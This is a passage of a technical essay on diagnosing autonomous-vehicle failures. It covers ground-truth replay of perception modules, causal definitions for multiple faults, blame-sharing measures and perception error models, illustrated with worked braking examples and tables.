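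The paper also reports a "reduction rate" of at least 98.5% on the real bugs. The rate is 1 − 1/|M|, where |M| is the number of messages in the recording, so whenever the tool is right, the rate depends only on the recording's length.

A better illustration of the tool's value is one of the PlanFuzz bugs, in which two obstacles standing entirely outside the lane made Apollo stop for good. The tool identified a faulty planning message, and PlanFuzz supplied a similar planning step that had gone well. Wan and colleagues then compared which lines of code ran in each, using a standard formula called Tarantula:

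suspiciousness of a line = f / (f + p)

f is the share of failed executions that ran the line, and p is the share of successful executions that ran it. (The paper prints one minus this value, which would rank the most suspicious lines last.) With one failed and one successful execution, the lines that ran only in the failed one rank highest. There were 53 of these out of about 400,000 lines, including the check for whether the vehicle had enough room to pass. The underlying mistake was a fixed setting for how much sideways room to leave around static obstacles.

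### One fault per case

The perfect module-level score was easier to achieve than it sounds. A program that always answered "planning" would have got seven of the eight real bugs right. In the other 39 cases, the team put the error into a module's output messages. For the 28 faults outside planning, the substitute overwrites those messages, so replacing that module's output was almost certain to remove the error. The 11 planning faults were just as easy to identify, because step 1 doesn't change planning's output and so leaves the error in place. The tool could still have gone wrong if, say, perfect perception had compensated for a prediction fault, and it's mildly reassuring that this never happened.

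The message-level test is also fairly lenient. Any message that carries the fault counts as a correct answer, so a correct answer is easy to get when the fault lasts through a long stretch of the drive, though the team tried to keep the injected errors small and their triggering conditions narrow.

A bigger limitation is that each case had only one module to find. The injected faults were designed that way. For the bugs from pull requests, the correct answer was the module that the developers had fixed, but other modules may also have contributed to the failure. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which diagnoses failures of autonomous heavy vehicles from recordings, cites an earlier study of 221 bugs in robot software, where failures often spanned several communicating components even when the fix changed only one file.

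Adding a second fault to the worked case gives an idea of how the tool would handle both. The speed and the true object list stay the same. In the table, "late track" means real perception has no stable track until the distance given.

| Two faults | Distance needed | True perception only | Ideal control only | All four replaced | Tool reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late track (40 m); control brakes at 4 m/s² | 43.1 m | stops | stops | stops | perception |
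| Late track (30 m); control brakes at 2 m/s² | 71.25 m | crashes | crashes | stops | nothing |
| Late track (30 m); planner waits 3.5 s | 71.25 m | crashes | crashes | crashes | planning |

In the first row, neither fault would cause a crash alone, so fixing either one prevents it. The tool reports perception only because it comes before control in the tool's list. The perception team gets the ticket, and the weak braking stays in the software until it contributes to another crash.

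The algorithm fails on the second row. The vehicle stops when all four substitutes are in place, which rules out a planning fault, but no single replacement prevents the crash, so the loop ends without an answer.

In the third row, the tool correctly identifies planning as a cause but doesn't then test perception. If the developers restore the one-second wait, the vehicle needs 33.75 m but has only 30 m, so it still crashes. A second run of the tool would then report perception. For failures like this one, naming only one module does little harm as long as someone reruns the scenario after the repair.

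Testing combinations of modules would handle the first two rows. The delta test already accepts any set of messages. Four replaceable modules have 15 possible combinations, and the tool tries at most five (all four together, then each alone). Testing the other ten would take another 10 to 20 minutes. The tool could then report every smallest combination whose replacement prevents the failure, which would be either perception or control alone in the first row, and both together in the second.

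Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, formally define such smallest sets, though for obstacles on a simulated track rather than software modules. In their example, either obstacles 3, 5 and 6 or obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce a crash. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore doesn't prevent the crash, but removing both 1 and 3 does. A tool that removed one obstacle at a time would wrongly rule out 1 and 3 as causes.

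### How likely are two causes?

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume only one module is faulty, but argue that this is nearly always true. Waymo's cars drive up to 18,000 miles between disengagements, when a person takes over from the automated system. Wan and colleagues infer from this that the chance of triggering a particular bug in any one mile is below 1/18,000. The chance of two independent bugs leading to the same violation would then be close to 1/18,000², or 1 in 324 million.

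This is the wrong probability to use because people run the tool after a failure, not on a randomly chosen mile of driving. Once one bug has occurred, the chance that a second, independent bug occurs in the same mile is 1/18,000 by the same reasoning, without squaring.

Even 1/18,000 is far too low, because it comes from counting disengagements. Errors that do no harm by themselves never lead to a disengagement, but they can combine to cause a crash, as in the first row of the table.

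The errors also may not be independent. Heavy rain can make a pedestrian harder to detect and also make the braking distance longer than the planner calculates. A half-hidden cyclist is hard for both perception and prediction.

A falsifier makes all of this worse because it searches for failures. Suppose that in the scenarios it tries, perception makes a serious error 10% of the time and planning does so 10% of the time, independently. A single error leads to a crash in 1% of cases, and both errors together lead to a crash in 50%. Of 10,000 scenarios, 1,800 contain exactly one error and produce 18 crashes, while 100 contain both and produce 50. Nearly three quarters of the crashes therefore involve both errors, although only 1% of the scenarios do.

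Those percentages are invented, but the result is plausible, because many of the falsifier collisions that Wang and colleagues examined had no single module at fault.

The single-cause assumption is a poor default for failures found by a falsifier. The tool's answer is still a useful first lead, especially when the all-substitute rerun fails and points to planning. But when the tool reports another module, an engineer should run the remaining single-module tests, which take only a few minutes, before ending the investigation.

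### Later tools

Work since 2024 has extended the what-if approach to search for wrong software settings. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, change both the scenario and the settings between reruns. They identify the road user that triggered the accident, compare runs to find the responsible module, and then search for the wrong setting that led to the accident. They studied 12 categories of accident. Fang, Tang and Liu (2025), in *Counterfactual-Based Root Cause Analysis for Misconfigurations in Autonomous Driving Systems*, also look for individual configuration parameters. Knowing which setting is wrong is more useful to a developer than knowing only the module, but searching the settings doesn't help if the fault lies in a detector's training.

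*ADSDx* (2025), an accident-diagnosis tool from Fudan and ShanghaiTech universities, seems closer to the original method. Zheng and colleagues group it with techniques that repeatedly rerun the simulation and substitute ground truth, and they cite the overhead of those reruns as a reason for avoiding them in their own tool.

How to handle two faults remains a largely open question. Shaw and colleagues reviewed 15 works on debugging these systems and concluded that linking a failure to one module's output at one moment remains difficult, even with Wan and colleagues' tool. Zheng and colleagues did not include that tool in their comparisons. They too assume one dominant faulty module per failure, and concede that this may oversimplify failures that build up across several modules. Their benchmark has no perception faults, because these would have to be reproducible and reliably labelled.

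## What follows when the hazard disappears, and what when it remains?

If the hazard disappears in a single perception rerun, that doesn't show that planning was fine, and if it remains, that doesn't show that planning was the problem. The stationary-car example is enough to show why, once the team has a second planner to try.

### Five crashes, one perception rerun

With the original planner's one-second wait, the ego vehicle needs 33.75 m to stop from 15 m/s. A planner that waits only 0.2 s cuts this to 21.75 m.

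The five crashes below differ only in the distance at which a stable track of the stationary car first exists, with real perception and with the true object list. The true list contains only what the sensors could see, so it includes the car from 60 m away on an open road, but only much later when a parked van blocks the view.

| Case | Track, real perception | Track, true list | True list only | Quicker planner only | Both |
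|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either fix works | 30 m | 60 m | stops | stops | stops |
| Only perception | 20 m | 60 m | stops | crashes | stops |
| Only planning | 30 m | 32 m | crashes | stops | stops |
| Both needed | 20 m | 32 m | crashes | crashes | stops |
| Neither enough | 20 m | 21 m | crashes | crashes | crashes |

The "true list only" column shows the ordinary perception rerun. The vehicle stops in both cases where the list includes the car from 60 m and crashes in the other three. From this column alone, an engineer can't distinguish "either fix works" from "only perception", or tell the three crashes apart.

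If the hazard disappears in replay, planning may still have been at fault, because a quicker planner might have prevented the crash even without better perception. If the hazard remains, planning may not be the only problem. Preventing the crash may require fixing both perception and planning, in which case a new planner alone would still hit the car, or even both fixes together may not be enough.

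If the hazard disappears in the rerun, perception as good as the substituted ground truth would have prevented this failure, with this planner in this scenario. If the hazard remains, perception that good would not have been enough on its own to prevent the failure. Neither result tests the planner, because both runs used the same one.

A crash that persists may still have changed a lot. The speed at impact is

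√( v² − 2a(d − v·τ) )

When both fixes are needed to prevent the crash, the original drive ends in an impact at 12.8 m/s (46 km/h), and either fix alone cuts this to 4.6 m/s. Someone who records only "still crashed" will conclude that fixing perception made no difference, when it removed almost two thirds of the impact speed. When even both fixes together don't prevent the crash, the true list alone cuts the impact speed only from 12.8 to 12.4 m/s, the quicker planner alone cuts it to 4.6 m/s, and both together cut it to 3 m/s. The robustness score doesn't show these differences, because the distance in any collision is zero and every one of these crashes therefore scores −1 under dist(t) > 1 m. The impact speed is therefore worth logging as well.

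A failure labelled "neither enough" may still have been avoidable. If the vehicle had approached the van at 14.3 m/s instead of 15, it would have stopped just over a metre short with both the true list and the quicker planner. Slowing down where the view is blocked is a planning decision, but this replacement planner doesn't slow down there.

### Two causes or none

The trouble starts with the but-for test itself. Write L for "the track was late" and S for "the planner was slow". Two of the cases then come down to

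either fix works: crash = L and S

both needed: crash = L or S

If the crash requires both faults, removing either one prevents it, so both are but-for causes. If either fault is enough to cause the crash, removing only one doesn't prevent it, so neither is a but-for cause.

Philosophers call the "or" pattern overdetermination. In *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015) trace the but-for idea to David Hume and note that it fails when there are independent causes. In their example, a user logging in to a server accepts its encryption key if at least two of three notaries vouch for it. An attacker supplies a false key, and all three notaries wrongly confirm it. If only one had answered correctly, the other two would still have formed a majority, so no single notary is a but-for cause of the break-in. Datta and colleagues instead look for sets of actions, and find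 three independent causes, one for each pair of notaries.

The late track and the slow planner are joint causes if fixing either one prevents the harm, because joint causes do harm only together. If both must be fixed, they are independent causes, each of which can do harm alone.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the best-known formal treatment. They describe a situation as variables linked by equations, like the two above, and apply the but-for test under altered circumstances. In their 2005 version, roughly, the late track is a cause of the "or" crash because the crash would depend on it if the planner had been quick. Halpern's 2015 revision lets the analyst hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Under that rule, neither fault is a cause by itself, but the two together are a cause.

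Even within one version, the answer can depend on how someone writes the equations. *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?* (Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani, 2017) illustrates this with three dials that can each be set to −1, 0 or 1. One lamp lights when at least two dials agree, and another lights when at least one of the three values is unused. These conditions are equivalent, since three dials use all three values only if no two agree. Yet with the dials at 1, −1 and −1, the 2015 definition makes the dial at 1 a cause of the second lamp being on but not of the first being on. The only reason is that the equations for the second lamp have extra variables to record which values are unused.

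That is awkward for debugging, because one engineer may model perception as a single component and another as five. Gössler and colleagues also fault these definitions for weak support for changes of state over time, which matters here because a driving log consists mostly of such changes.

Another, smaller mismatch is that an intervention in the Halpern-Pearl setting fixes the value of a variable, but a true object list changes with where the ego vehicle goes. *Causality and Decision-making* (Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym, 2025) proposes a logic in which an intervention can replace the rule by which a component behaves. That is much closer to using an oracle substitute or swapping in another planner.

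### Preventing a failure and producing one

In *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems*, Dimitrova, Majumdar and Prabhu distinguish two easily confused questions about a faulty component or set of components. Fault mitigation concerns whether its correct behaviour would have prevented the failure despite the faults elsewhere. Fault manifestation concerns whether its faulty behaviour was enough to produce the failure even if everything else had worked. Their analysis covers any system whose parts keep reacting to each other.

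In their running example, three components share a solar battery and may together draw at most 31 units of energy per step. One of them, the regulator, allocates the energy and must cut its own use when another component takes too much. A second component is allocated 12 units but draws 18 and then 20. The regulator should drop from 7 units to 1, but stays at 7. The third component draws its permitted 6 units, so the total reaches 33.

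The total would have been 25 if the second component had kept to 12, and 27 if the regulator had cut back to 1. Either correction alone prevents the failure, so this is another "either fix works" case. The regulator resembles a planner that receives flawed perception. Its draw of 7 units was within the original plan, and became a fault only because the specification requires the regulator to make up for other components' excess.

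With two modules, engineers can use the same reruns to find which corrections would prevent a failure and which faults are enough to produce it. If the car still crashes with true perception and the original planner, correcting perception alone can't prevent the failure, and the planner's behaviour is enough to produce it. Engineers can also test whether perception errors are enough to produce a failure by inserting recorded errors into a drive that went well. With more modules, the two questions need separate searches. Yaacov and colleagues stress that engineers who know how to reproduce a failure don't necessarily know how to fix it. They recommend using the sets that prevent a failure to plan repairs, and the sets that produce it to generate more failing tests.

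Dimitrova and colleagues work from one log and the written specifications without rerunning anything, so they have to assume how an uncorrected component would react to new input. One assumption is that its fault vanishes as soon as the input changes. The other is that it may also keep producing the logged output. They give an example in which each assumption leads to the wrong answer.

Rerunning the real component avoids having to guess what it would have done. *A Hybrid Approach to Causality Analysis* (Wang, Geoffroy and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with a pump that gives a patient painkillers. A sensor measures the patient's blood oxygen, and a controller uses the reading to limit how long the pump may run. The true level is 71%, but the sensor reports 75%. The controller also makes a mistake, allowing three units of time where its table allows one. The pump runs for two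 units, and the patient's oxygen falls below the critical level of 70%.

Whether a correct reading would have protected the patient depends on what the faulty controller does when it receives 71. If it allows zero or one unit of time, the level stays safe and the sensor error was a but-for cause. If it allows two or more, the patient still gets too much. The team's earlier method assumed that the controller would repeat its output of three, so under that method the sensor was not a cause. The newer method instead runs the controller on the corrected reading.

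Ground-truth replay does the same for a whole car, and the simulator also computes the physical consequences. But the pump method requires a rerun component to always give the same output for the same input, which engineers can't assume of driving software.

### Fault needs a specification

A planner that waits one second can be called faulty only if someone has written down how long it may wait. It isn't faulty just because a quicker one exists.

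Research on fault ascription, which means blaming a system failure on the faults of particular components, starts from such specifications. Gössler and Aştefănoaei (2014), in *Blaming in Component-Based Real-Time Systems*, test a suspected component in four steps:

1. Keep its log up to the point where it first broke its specification, and discard the rest.
2. Discard whatever in the other components' logs could not have happened if the suspect had behaved correctly.
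3. Continue the shortened logs in every way that the specifications allow. A log that still contains another component's fault stays as it is.
4. If every resulting history is safe, the suspect's fault was a cause of the failure.

The second step matters because correcting one component changes what the others do. *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) mentions a published counterexample in which an earlier method from Gössler's group missed causes because it did not fully capture these effects.

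Gössler and Aştefănoaei illustrate the test with three processes, here called A, B and C, that take turns using a shared resource. In one log, B and C both start too early. B overlaps with A, but C doesn't overlap with any other process, so only B's fault is a cause. C's fault is like a detector missing a car on the far side of a barrier. In another log, B finishes late and C starts early, so they overlap. If either had behaved correctly, they would not have overlapped, so both faults are causes.

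They also tried the method on a model of a pacemaker with two faulty timers. One sent a pacing signal to the heart's atrium 200 ms after the last ventricular beat, although the required minimum was 850 ms. The other failed to send an internal "ready" signal. The method identified only the first timer as the cause, because the early pacing signal didn't depend on the missing "ready" signal.

The difference from ground-truth replay is in the replacement. Replay uses ideal output, whereas fault ascription considers any output that meets the specification, including the worst that is still acceptable. For the stationary car, let d_min be the distance by which perception must have a stable track, and τ_max the longest wait that the planner is allowed. If both modules comply, the vehicle stops in time whenever

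v·τ_max + v²/(2a) < d_min

Many pairs of values satisfy this, and different pairs can lead to opposite verdicts about the same drive. The table applies two pairs to the crash that either fix would prevent, where the real track appeared at 30 m and the planner waited 1 s.

| Specification | Distance needed if the planner complies | Perception (30 m) | Planner (1 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track by 35 m, wait at most 1 s | 33.75 m | too late | complies |
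| Track by 28 m, wait at most 0.5 s | 26.25 m | complies | too slow |

Both specifications are safe, and no rerun can show which one the company should have adopted. In both cases the ground-truth rerun ends with the vehicle 26.25 m from the car, and the ticket probably goes to the perception team, even though that team's software worked as required under the second specification.

A module can also break its specification without causing the failure. Datta and colleagues take an example from the film *Flight*, in which a pilot drinks and takes cocaine before flying a passenger plane that goes into a dive. The pilot broke the rules, but the plane dived because maintenance staff had not replaced a worn part. Similarly, suppose perception had to start tracking the stationary car by 31 m but started only at 30 m. That is a fault, but with the original planner the vehicle would still have crashed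 if tracking had started at 31 m.

In that last example, the specifications are incompatible, because a track at 31 m is compliant but the planner needs 33.75 m. Gössler and Aştefănoaei rule this out by requiring that the system be safe whenever all components meet their specifications. They prove that, under this condition, every failure is caused by at least one component fault.

Driving software rarely comes with specifications this complete. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, point out that machine-learned models lack an explicit specification of what they are supposed to do, which is one reason they don't behave like ordinary software modules. A specification for detecting pedestrians would have to state at what distance and in what weather the detector must work, how much of the pedestrian may be hidden, and how often the detector may miss. Without one, engineers can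 still find out which changes would have prevented a crash. The company must then decide which team should make the change, and cost is a good basis for that decision.

### Dividing the blame

For two modules, a full set has four runs: the original drive, one rerun with each fix, and one with both. That is two more reruns than the usual perception test, and it separates all five cases in the first table. However, it requires choosing a replacement planner, and that choice affects the verdicts. If the replacement braked at once, 0.2 s sooner, the vehicle would need only 18.75 m to stop, and three of the five verdicts would change. "Only perception" would become "either fix works", and "both needed" and "neither enough" would each become "only planning".

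Managers may want a percentage per module. A common way to get one is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. It averages how much each fix adds over every order in which the fixes could be made. Let f be 1 if the vehicle stops and 0 if it crashes. Perception's share is then

½ [ f(perception) − f(no fix) ] + ½ [ f(both) − f(planning) ]

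Another measure is the degree of responsibility, which Yaacov and colleagues use to rank obstacles. An item's degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of changes that includes the item and prevents the failure, counting only sets in which every change is needed. If no such set exists, the degree is 0. The table lists the degree for perception first, then for planning.

| Case | Shapley shares | Degrees of responsibility |
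|---|---|---|
| Either fix works | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 |
| Only perception | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Only planning | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Both needed | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Neither enough | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The Shapley shares are the same whether either fix works alone or both are needed, although a team can pick the cheaper repair in the first case and has to make both in the second. The degree of responsibility distinguishes these cases. Because the components' degrees don't add up to 1, they are no use for dividing costs. *Responsibility and blame* suggests using the measure in design to assess fault tolerance, since a system in which no component has a high degree doesn't depend heavily on any single one.

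The shares also depend on what f measures. In the "only perception" crash, the impact speed is 12.8 m/s in the original drive, 4.6 m/s with the quicker planner, and zero with the true list. If f records only whether the vehicle crashed, perception gets 100% of the credit. If f is the reduction in impact speed, perception gets 68% and planning 32%. If f is the reduction in kinetic energy, which is arguably closer to the harm done, the split is 56% to 44%. All three splits come from the same four runs. Because the percentages are partly a choice, a report that gives them should also include the runs, which are the evidence.

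### An early test on image captions

People had tried correcting one module at a time in other kinds of software. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) did so with a system that captions images. A visual detector lists what is in the image, using a vocabulary of 1,000 words. A language model turns those words into 500 candidate sentences without access to the image. A reranker then compares the sentences with the image and picks one.

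No simulator can supply the true output for a photograph, so paid online workers provided it. They corrected the list of words, flagged sentences that were badly written or made no sense, or picked the best of the reranker's top ten captions. For 1,000 images, the team fed each correction back into the system, ran the remaining modules, and had workers judge the final caption.

| Corrected module | Satisfactory captions | Relative improvement |
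|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help most, but it didn't, which is a good argument for running the experiment before assigning the work. The 27% doesn't measure how bad the reranker was, because the reranker comes last and a person doing its job can reject sentences that the earlier modules got wrong. An ideal planner would have the same advantage, because it could drive cautiously enough to survive many perception errors.

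The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything, so on average the modules look nearly independent. They look much less independent in individual images. In one, the caption mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had proposed the word with a middling score of 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. Nushi and colleagues call such modules entangled and conclude that nobody could separate their individual effects on the mistake. The table also omits the results of correcting the modules in pairs, so it can't be used to compute Shapley shares, which require all eight combinations of the three corrections.

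Some corrections made the captions worse. For an image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers corrected the list, the language model produced a caption about a person, because a teddy bear in glasses was an unlikely combination under the model. Correcting only the activities in the word lists lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. Correcting only the objects raised it to 69.1%, but correcting the activities as well brought it down to 68.0%. These drops amount to 7 and 11 images out of 1,000 and could easily be noise in the ratings, so the individual examples are better evidence that a correct input can produce a worse output.

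### When true perception makes driving worse

The same thing can happen to a planner that engineers have tuned to one detector's flaws. Suppose a detector draws the boxes around parked vehicles 0.4 m too wide on each side. In testing, the ego vehicle stays too far from parked vehicles, so the team reduces the planner's side margin to 0.3 m from the box. The real gap is then 0.7 m, which is above the required 0.5 m.

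Suppose the detector misses a parked van entirely and the ego vehicle scrapes it. In the rerun, the true object list includes the van with a box of exactly the right width, and the planner leaves its usual 0.3 m, violating the requirement again. Because the hazard remains, the engineer blames planning, although the detector's normal output, which pads boxes by 0.4 m, would have kept the vehicle 0.7 m away. Adding the same padding to the true boxes would reveal the mistake.

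Correcting only one of two errors that cancel out can also do harm, as in the localization example. Dimitrova and colleagues warn more generally that "two wrongs can make a right".

The closest later evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who studied systems in which one machine-learning model feeds another. They showed that improving the first model can make the second perform worse, even after the second is retrained on the improved input. This happened in experiments with a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images.

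Improving one model may not improve a second model that uses its output. The first model may improve in a way that is useless or harmful to the second. For example, a model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, which makes it harder for a second model to identify breeds. The second model may also be too simple to use the better input, or may need more training examples than it has. When two models feed a third, their errors may offset each other, so improving only one of them can make the third model's results worse.

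A replay should be more vulnerable to this than Wu and colleagues' systems, because nobody retrains or retunes the planner before giving it the true list. But they studied a detector, whose output doesn't change its next input, and many planners are hand-written rules that weren't trained on a particular detector's output. The most direct hint from driving is Nguyen and colleagues' observation that planners with noise-free inputs leave minimal safety margins. How often a true list makes a planner fail seems to be an open question.

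A team can measure how often the true list causes new failures in its own software by replaying drives that originally went well. Replaying only failed drives can't reveal these new failures, because those drives had already failed. Nushi and colleagues had the equivalent of both groups in their image captions. Most of the improvement came from images whose original captions were unsatisfactory, while some fixes slightly worsened captions that had been satisfactory. If the true list causes collisions in, say, 3% of drives that were originally safe, a hazard that remains in a rerun is weaker evidence against the planner than it seems.

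It also helps to check whether the second failure is the same as the first. Yaacov and colleagues label each crash by the obstacle the ego vehicle hits, and they count a change as removing the original failure even if the vehicle then hits something else. By that rule, if the ego vehicle now avoids the stationary car but hits a cyclist in the next lane, the original hazard has disappeared and the engineer has a new crash to investigate.

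## Do the perception errors reproduce the failure when they are put back in?

A ground-truth replay removes the perception errors from a failed drive. Engineers can also do the reverse by adding errors to the true object list and checking whether the vehicle crashes. In the worked case, the vehicle stops in time when the true list includes the stationary car from 60 m. If an engineer deletes the car from the first 20 lists, the planner cannot react to it until 30 m, and the vehicle hits the car at 6.7 m/s, as it did originally. The replay had already shown that the errors were necessary for this crash, and this test shows that they were also sufficient with this planner and at this speed.

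Adding back every recorded error and changing nothing else recreates the original drive, so the vehicle should crash again. This rerun is mainly a check on the records. If the vehicle stops instead, the list of errors is probably incomplete, perhaps because it omits perception's delay. Adding back only the missed detections, or only the position errors, is more informative. Replacing prediction, localization and control with ideal versions also helps, because any crash must then come from the perception errors and the planner's response to them.

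The errors can come from the log of the failed drive, from a statistical model of the detector, or from a search for the smallest error that does harm.

### Adding recorded errors as offsets

To reuse the errors in a log, the engineer subtracts the true values from the reported ones in each object list and stores the differences, along with any missed objects and phantoms. During the rerun, the oracle substitute adds these differences to the current true values.

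Playing back the recorded positions would introduce new errors as soon as the vehicle left its original trajectory. Suppose perception originally placed a car at 20.5 m when it was 20 m away. In the rerun, the vehicle brakes slightly earlier and is 25 m from the car at the same moment. Playback would still give 20.5 m, an error of 4.5 m that did not occur in the original run. Adding the original 0.5 m offset to the true distance gives 25.5 m.

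The engineer also has to decide whether each error should recur by time or by distance. In the worked case, the misses lasted two seconds and ended at 30 m. If the vehicle approaches at 10 m/s in the rerun, misses that last two seconds end at 40 m, while misses tied to distance still end at 30 m. Distance is the better choice if the car was missed because it was too small in the image, and time is better if the cause was two seconds of glare from a low sun.

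A crash in such a rerun shows that these errors are enough to cause the failure in this scenario, but not how often the detector makes them.

### Where could a perception error matter?

Some scenarios end the same way whatever perception reports, and adding errors to those is a waste of simulator time. Dreossi and colleagues find the others with a method they call compositional falsification:

1. Record the starting conditions that were safe in the perfect-classifier runs described earlier.
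2. Repeat those runs with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the conditions that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. This is the region of uncertainty.
4. Search the real classifier for images that belong to this region and that it gets wrong.
5. Run the whole system on those images and see which ones lead to a violation.

The worked case can show the region if we add a short-range radar that always detects the stationary car at 20 m. The planner still waits one second, and the camera can supply a track from 60 m at best.

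| Approach speed | Camera always right | Camera always wrong | What camera errors can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10.6 m/s | stops | stops | missing the car can't cause a crash |
| 10.6 to 21.5 m/s | stops | crashes | missing the car may cause a crash |
| Above 21.5 m/s | crashes | crashes | no camera improvement prevents the crash |

The original speed of 15 m/s is in the middle row, where a perception failure is possible. Confirming that one happens requires real errors, so the method searches for them next.

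In the emergency-braking study, the starting speed ranged up to 40 mph and the distance up to 60 m. Dreossi and colleagues generated pictures of a car on a desert road, varying its distance, its sideways position and the brightness. They used 1,000 sampled pictures to build a simple map of where each classifier failed. One classifier, AlexNet, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, between the two lanes.

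They then paired these pictures with starting conditions. At 27 mph and 45 m, a picture with the car in the middle gave a robustness of −23.86. When they moved the car to one side, where AlexNet recognised it, the robustness rose to +9.09. At 31 mph and 56 m, the same change raised it from −24.38 to +12.41. These comparisons are good evidence because only the picture changed.

A second study used a simulated car that had to brake for cows. The car's classifier was 95% accurate on validation images, yet most of the misclassified images the team tried led to a collision.

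The region is a good guide to where to search, but it isn't a proof. It assumes that perception does the most harm when it is always wrong. That is plausible for a classifier that only reports whether a car is ahead, but an object list can be wrong in many more ways. For example, a phantom object in the vehicle's lane might make it swerve into traffic in a scenario that is safe with both a perfect list and an empty one.

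### Drawing errors from a model

A perception error model replaces the sensors and the detector with statistics. It takes the true objects W and returns a list with errors E of the kind the real system makes:

PEM(W) ≈ W + E

In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted such models to Apollo's perception software. They ran the software on recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each, and compared its output with the annotated true objects. They divided the vehicle's surroundings into cells 30 degrees wide and 10 m deep, with four levels of visibility for each cell. Each combination of cell and visibility level has its own probability that a detected object stays detected in the next frame, its own probability that a missed object reappears, and its own spread of errors in distance and direction.

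Each frame's errors must depend on the errors in the frame before. Suppose a detector finds the stationary car in 80% of lists. In the worked case, missing it in the first 18 lists is enough to cause a crash. If each miss is independent, the chance of missing all 18 is 0.2¹⁸, or about one in four trillion. If the detection rate is still 80% but a car missed in one list has a 90% chance of being missed in the next, the chance is 0.2 × 0.9¹⁷, or about 3%.

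Piazzoni and colleagues put their models into a closed-loop simulation with Apollo. They tested camera, lidar and combined setups in three scenarios, with 500 runs for each pairing of setup and scenario and 250 error-free runs per scenario. They treated any gap under 1 m as seriously as a collision. With the camera model, Apollo could not safely handle a jaywalking pedestrian. The camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar did, but its position errors were so large that Apollo did not predict the collision. When Apollo approached a slower car, the camera setup was safe in 38.4% of runs. The third scenario, which combined the slower car and the pedestrian, was safer for every setup because Apollo drove more slowly. Whether a detector's usual errors are enough to cause a crash therefore depends on how the planner is driving.

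Sampling measures how often errors of a given kind are enough to cause a failure, as long as the error model is realistic. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how realistic such models are in *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*. Using recordings from a fleet of test vehicles, they gave a planner either the true objects or the output of a real perception and prediction system, and recorded whether its path would hit something within three seconds. They did the same with four error models. The table shows results for a planner that chooses both manoeuvres and trajectories, and its last column is calculated from the published scores.

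| Planner's input | Collisions reproduced, per 100 with real perception | Extra collisions |
|---|---|---|
| True objects and true future paths | 58 | 10 |
| Simple random noise | 93 | 169 |
| Noise with the measured spread of errors | 94 | 271 |
| Noise that depends on each object | 64 | 10 |
| Neural network that sees the whole scene | 74 | 14 |

With perfect inputs, 42 of every 100 collisions did not appear. The simple noise models reproduced nearly all of them, but only by making the planner collide indiscriminately. The second of these models had the right distribution of error sizes but failed because it spread the errors evenly over all objects, while real errors concentrate on particular ones, such as partly hidden pedestrians. The best model used the map and the hidden areas as well as the objects, and could also produce phantom objects, which the model of Piazzoni and colleagues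 can't.

In the scenarios with the 10 extra collisions in the first row, the planner collided with perfect inputs but not with the real, flawed ones. That gives a rough figure for how often perfect perception makes a plan worse, although it comes from single three-second plans, not complete drives.

Wong and colleagues also tested a simpler car-following planner, for which perfect inputs reproduced only 32.4% of the collisions. That figure may be wrong, because the same row of the table gives an overlap of 52.9% between the two sets of collisions, and by the paper's formulas the overlap can't exceed the share reproduced.

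In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) compared types of perception error in closed-loop simulations of a vehicle crossing a junction without traffic lights. They ran 8,695 simulations with correct perception and 9,661 with added errors. Missed detections, blind regions, phantom objects, delay and a drift in the angle of objects all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A drift in a straight line brought the vehicle closer to others but didn't significantly increase collisions. The method doesn't require errors calibrated to a real detector, so the results show what each type of error can do at this junction, but not how much of the danger on real roads comes from each.

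### Searching for the smallest harmful error

Random sampling can miss rare combinations of errors. In the worked case, suppose the tracker gives the stationary car a new identity after any gap, and the planner restarts its one-second wait for every new track. The true list includes the car from 60 m, but perception misses it once at 46.5 m and once at 31.5 m, each time just before the planner would have braked. The last track starts at 30 m, and the vehicle hits the car at 6.7 m/s. Perception detects the car in 29 of the 31 lists between 60 m and 15 m, yet the impact is faster than the 3 m/s that results from missing the first 18 lists in a row.

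Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for the errors with the highest perception score that still make the vehicle break a driving rule. Their program first deletes each road user for the whole drive and records which deletions cause a collision. It then uses repeated halving to find a shorter gap in the detections that still causes one. Finally, it restores some of the missed detections at random, adds small errors in position and direction, and keeps each change that raises the score without preventing the collision.

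They tested two planners in five simulated scenarios, after tuning the system until 100 random samples from an error model caused no collisions in any scenario. The search still found perception errors that caused collisions in all five. In a left turn across traffic, one missed detection out of 390 and position errors averaging 6 cm were enough to cause a collision. The perception score for that drive was 0.98 out of 1. Most of the errors they found scored better than 99% of the same detector's results on held-out nuScenes recordings. Following a car in the same lane was harder to disrupt. The best-scoring failure there needed 148 missed detections out of 475 and scored 0.81.

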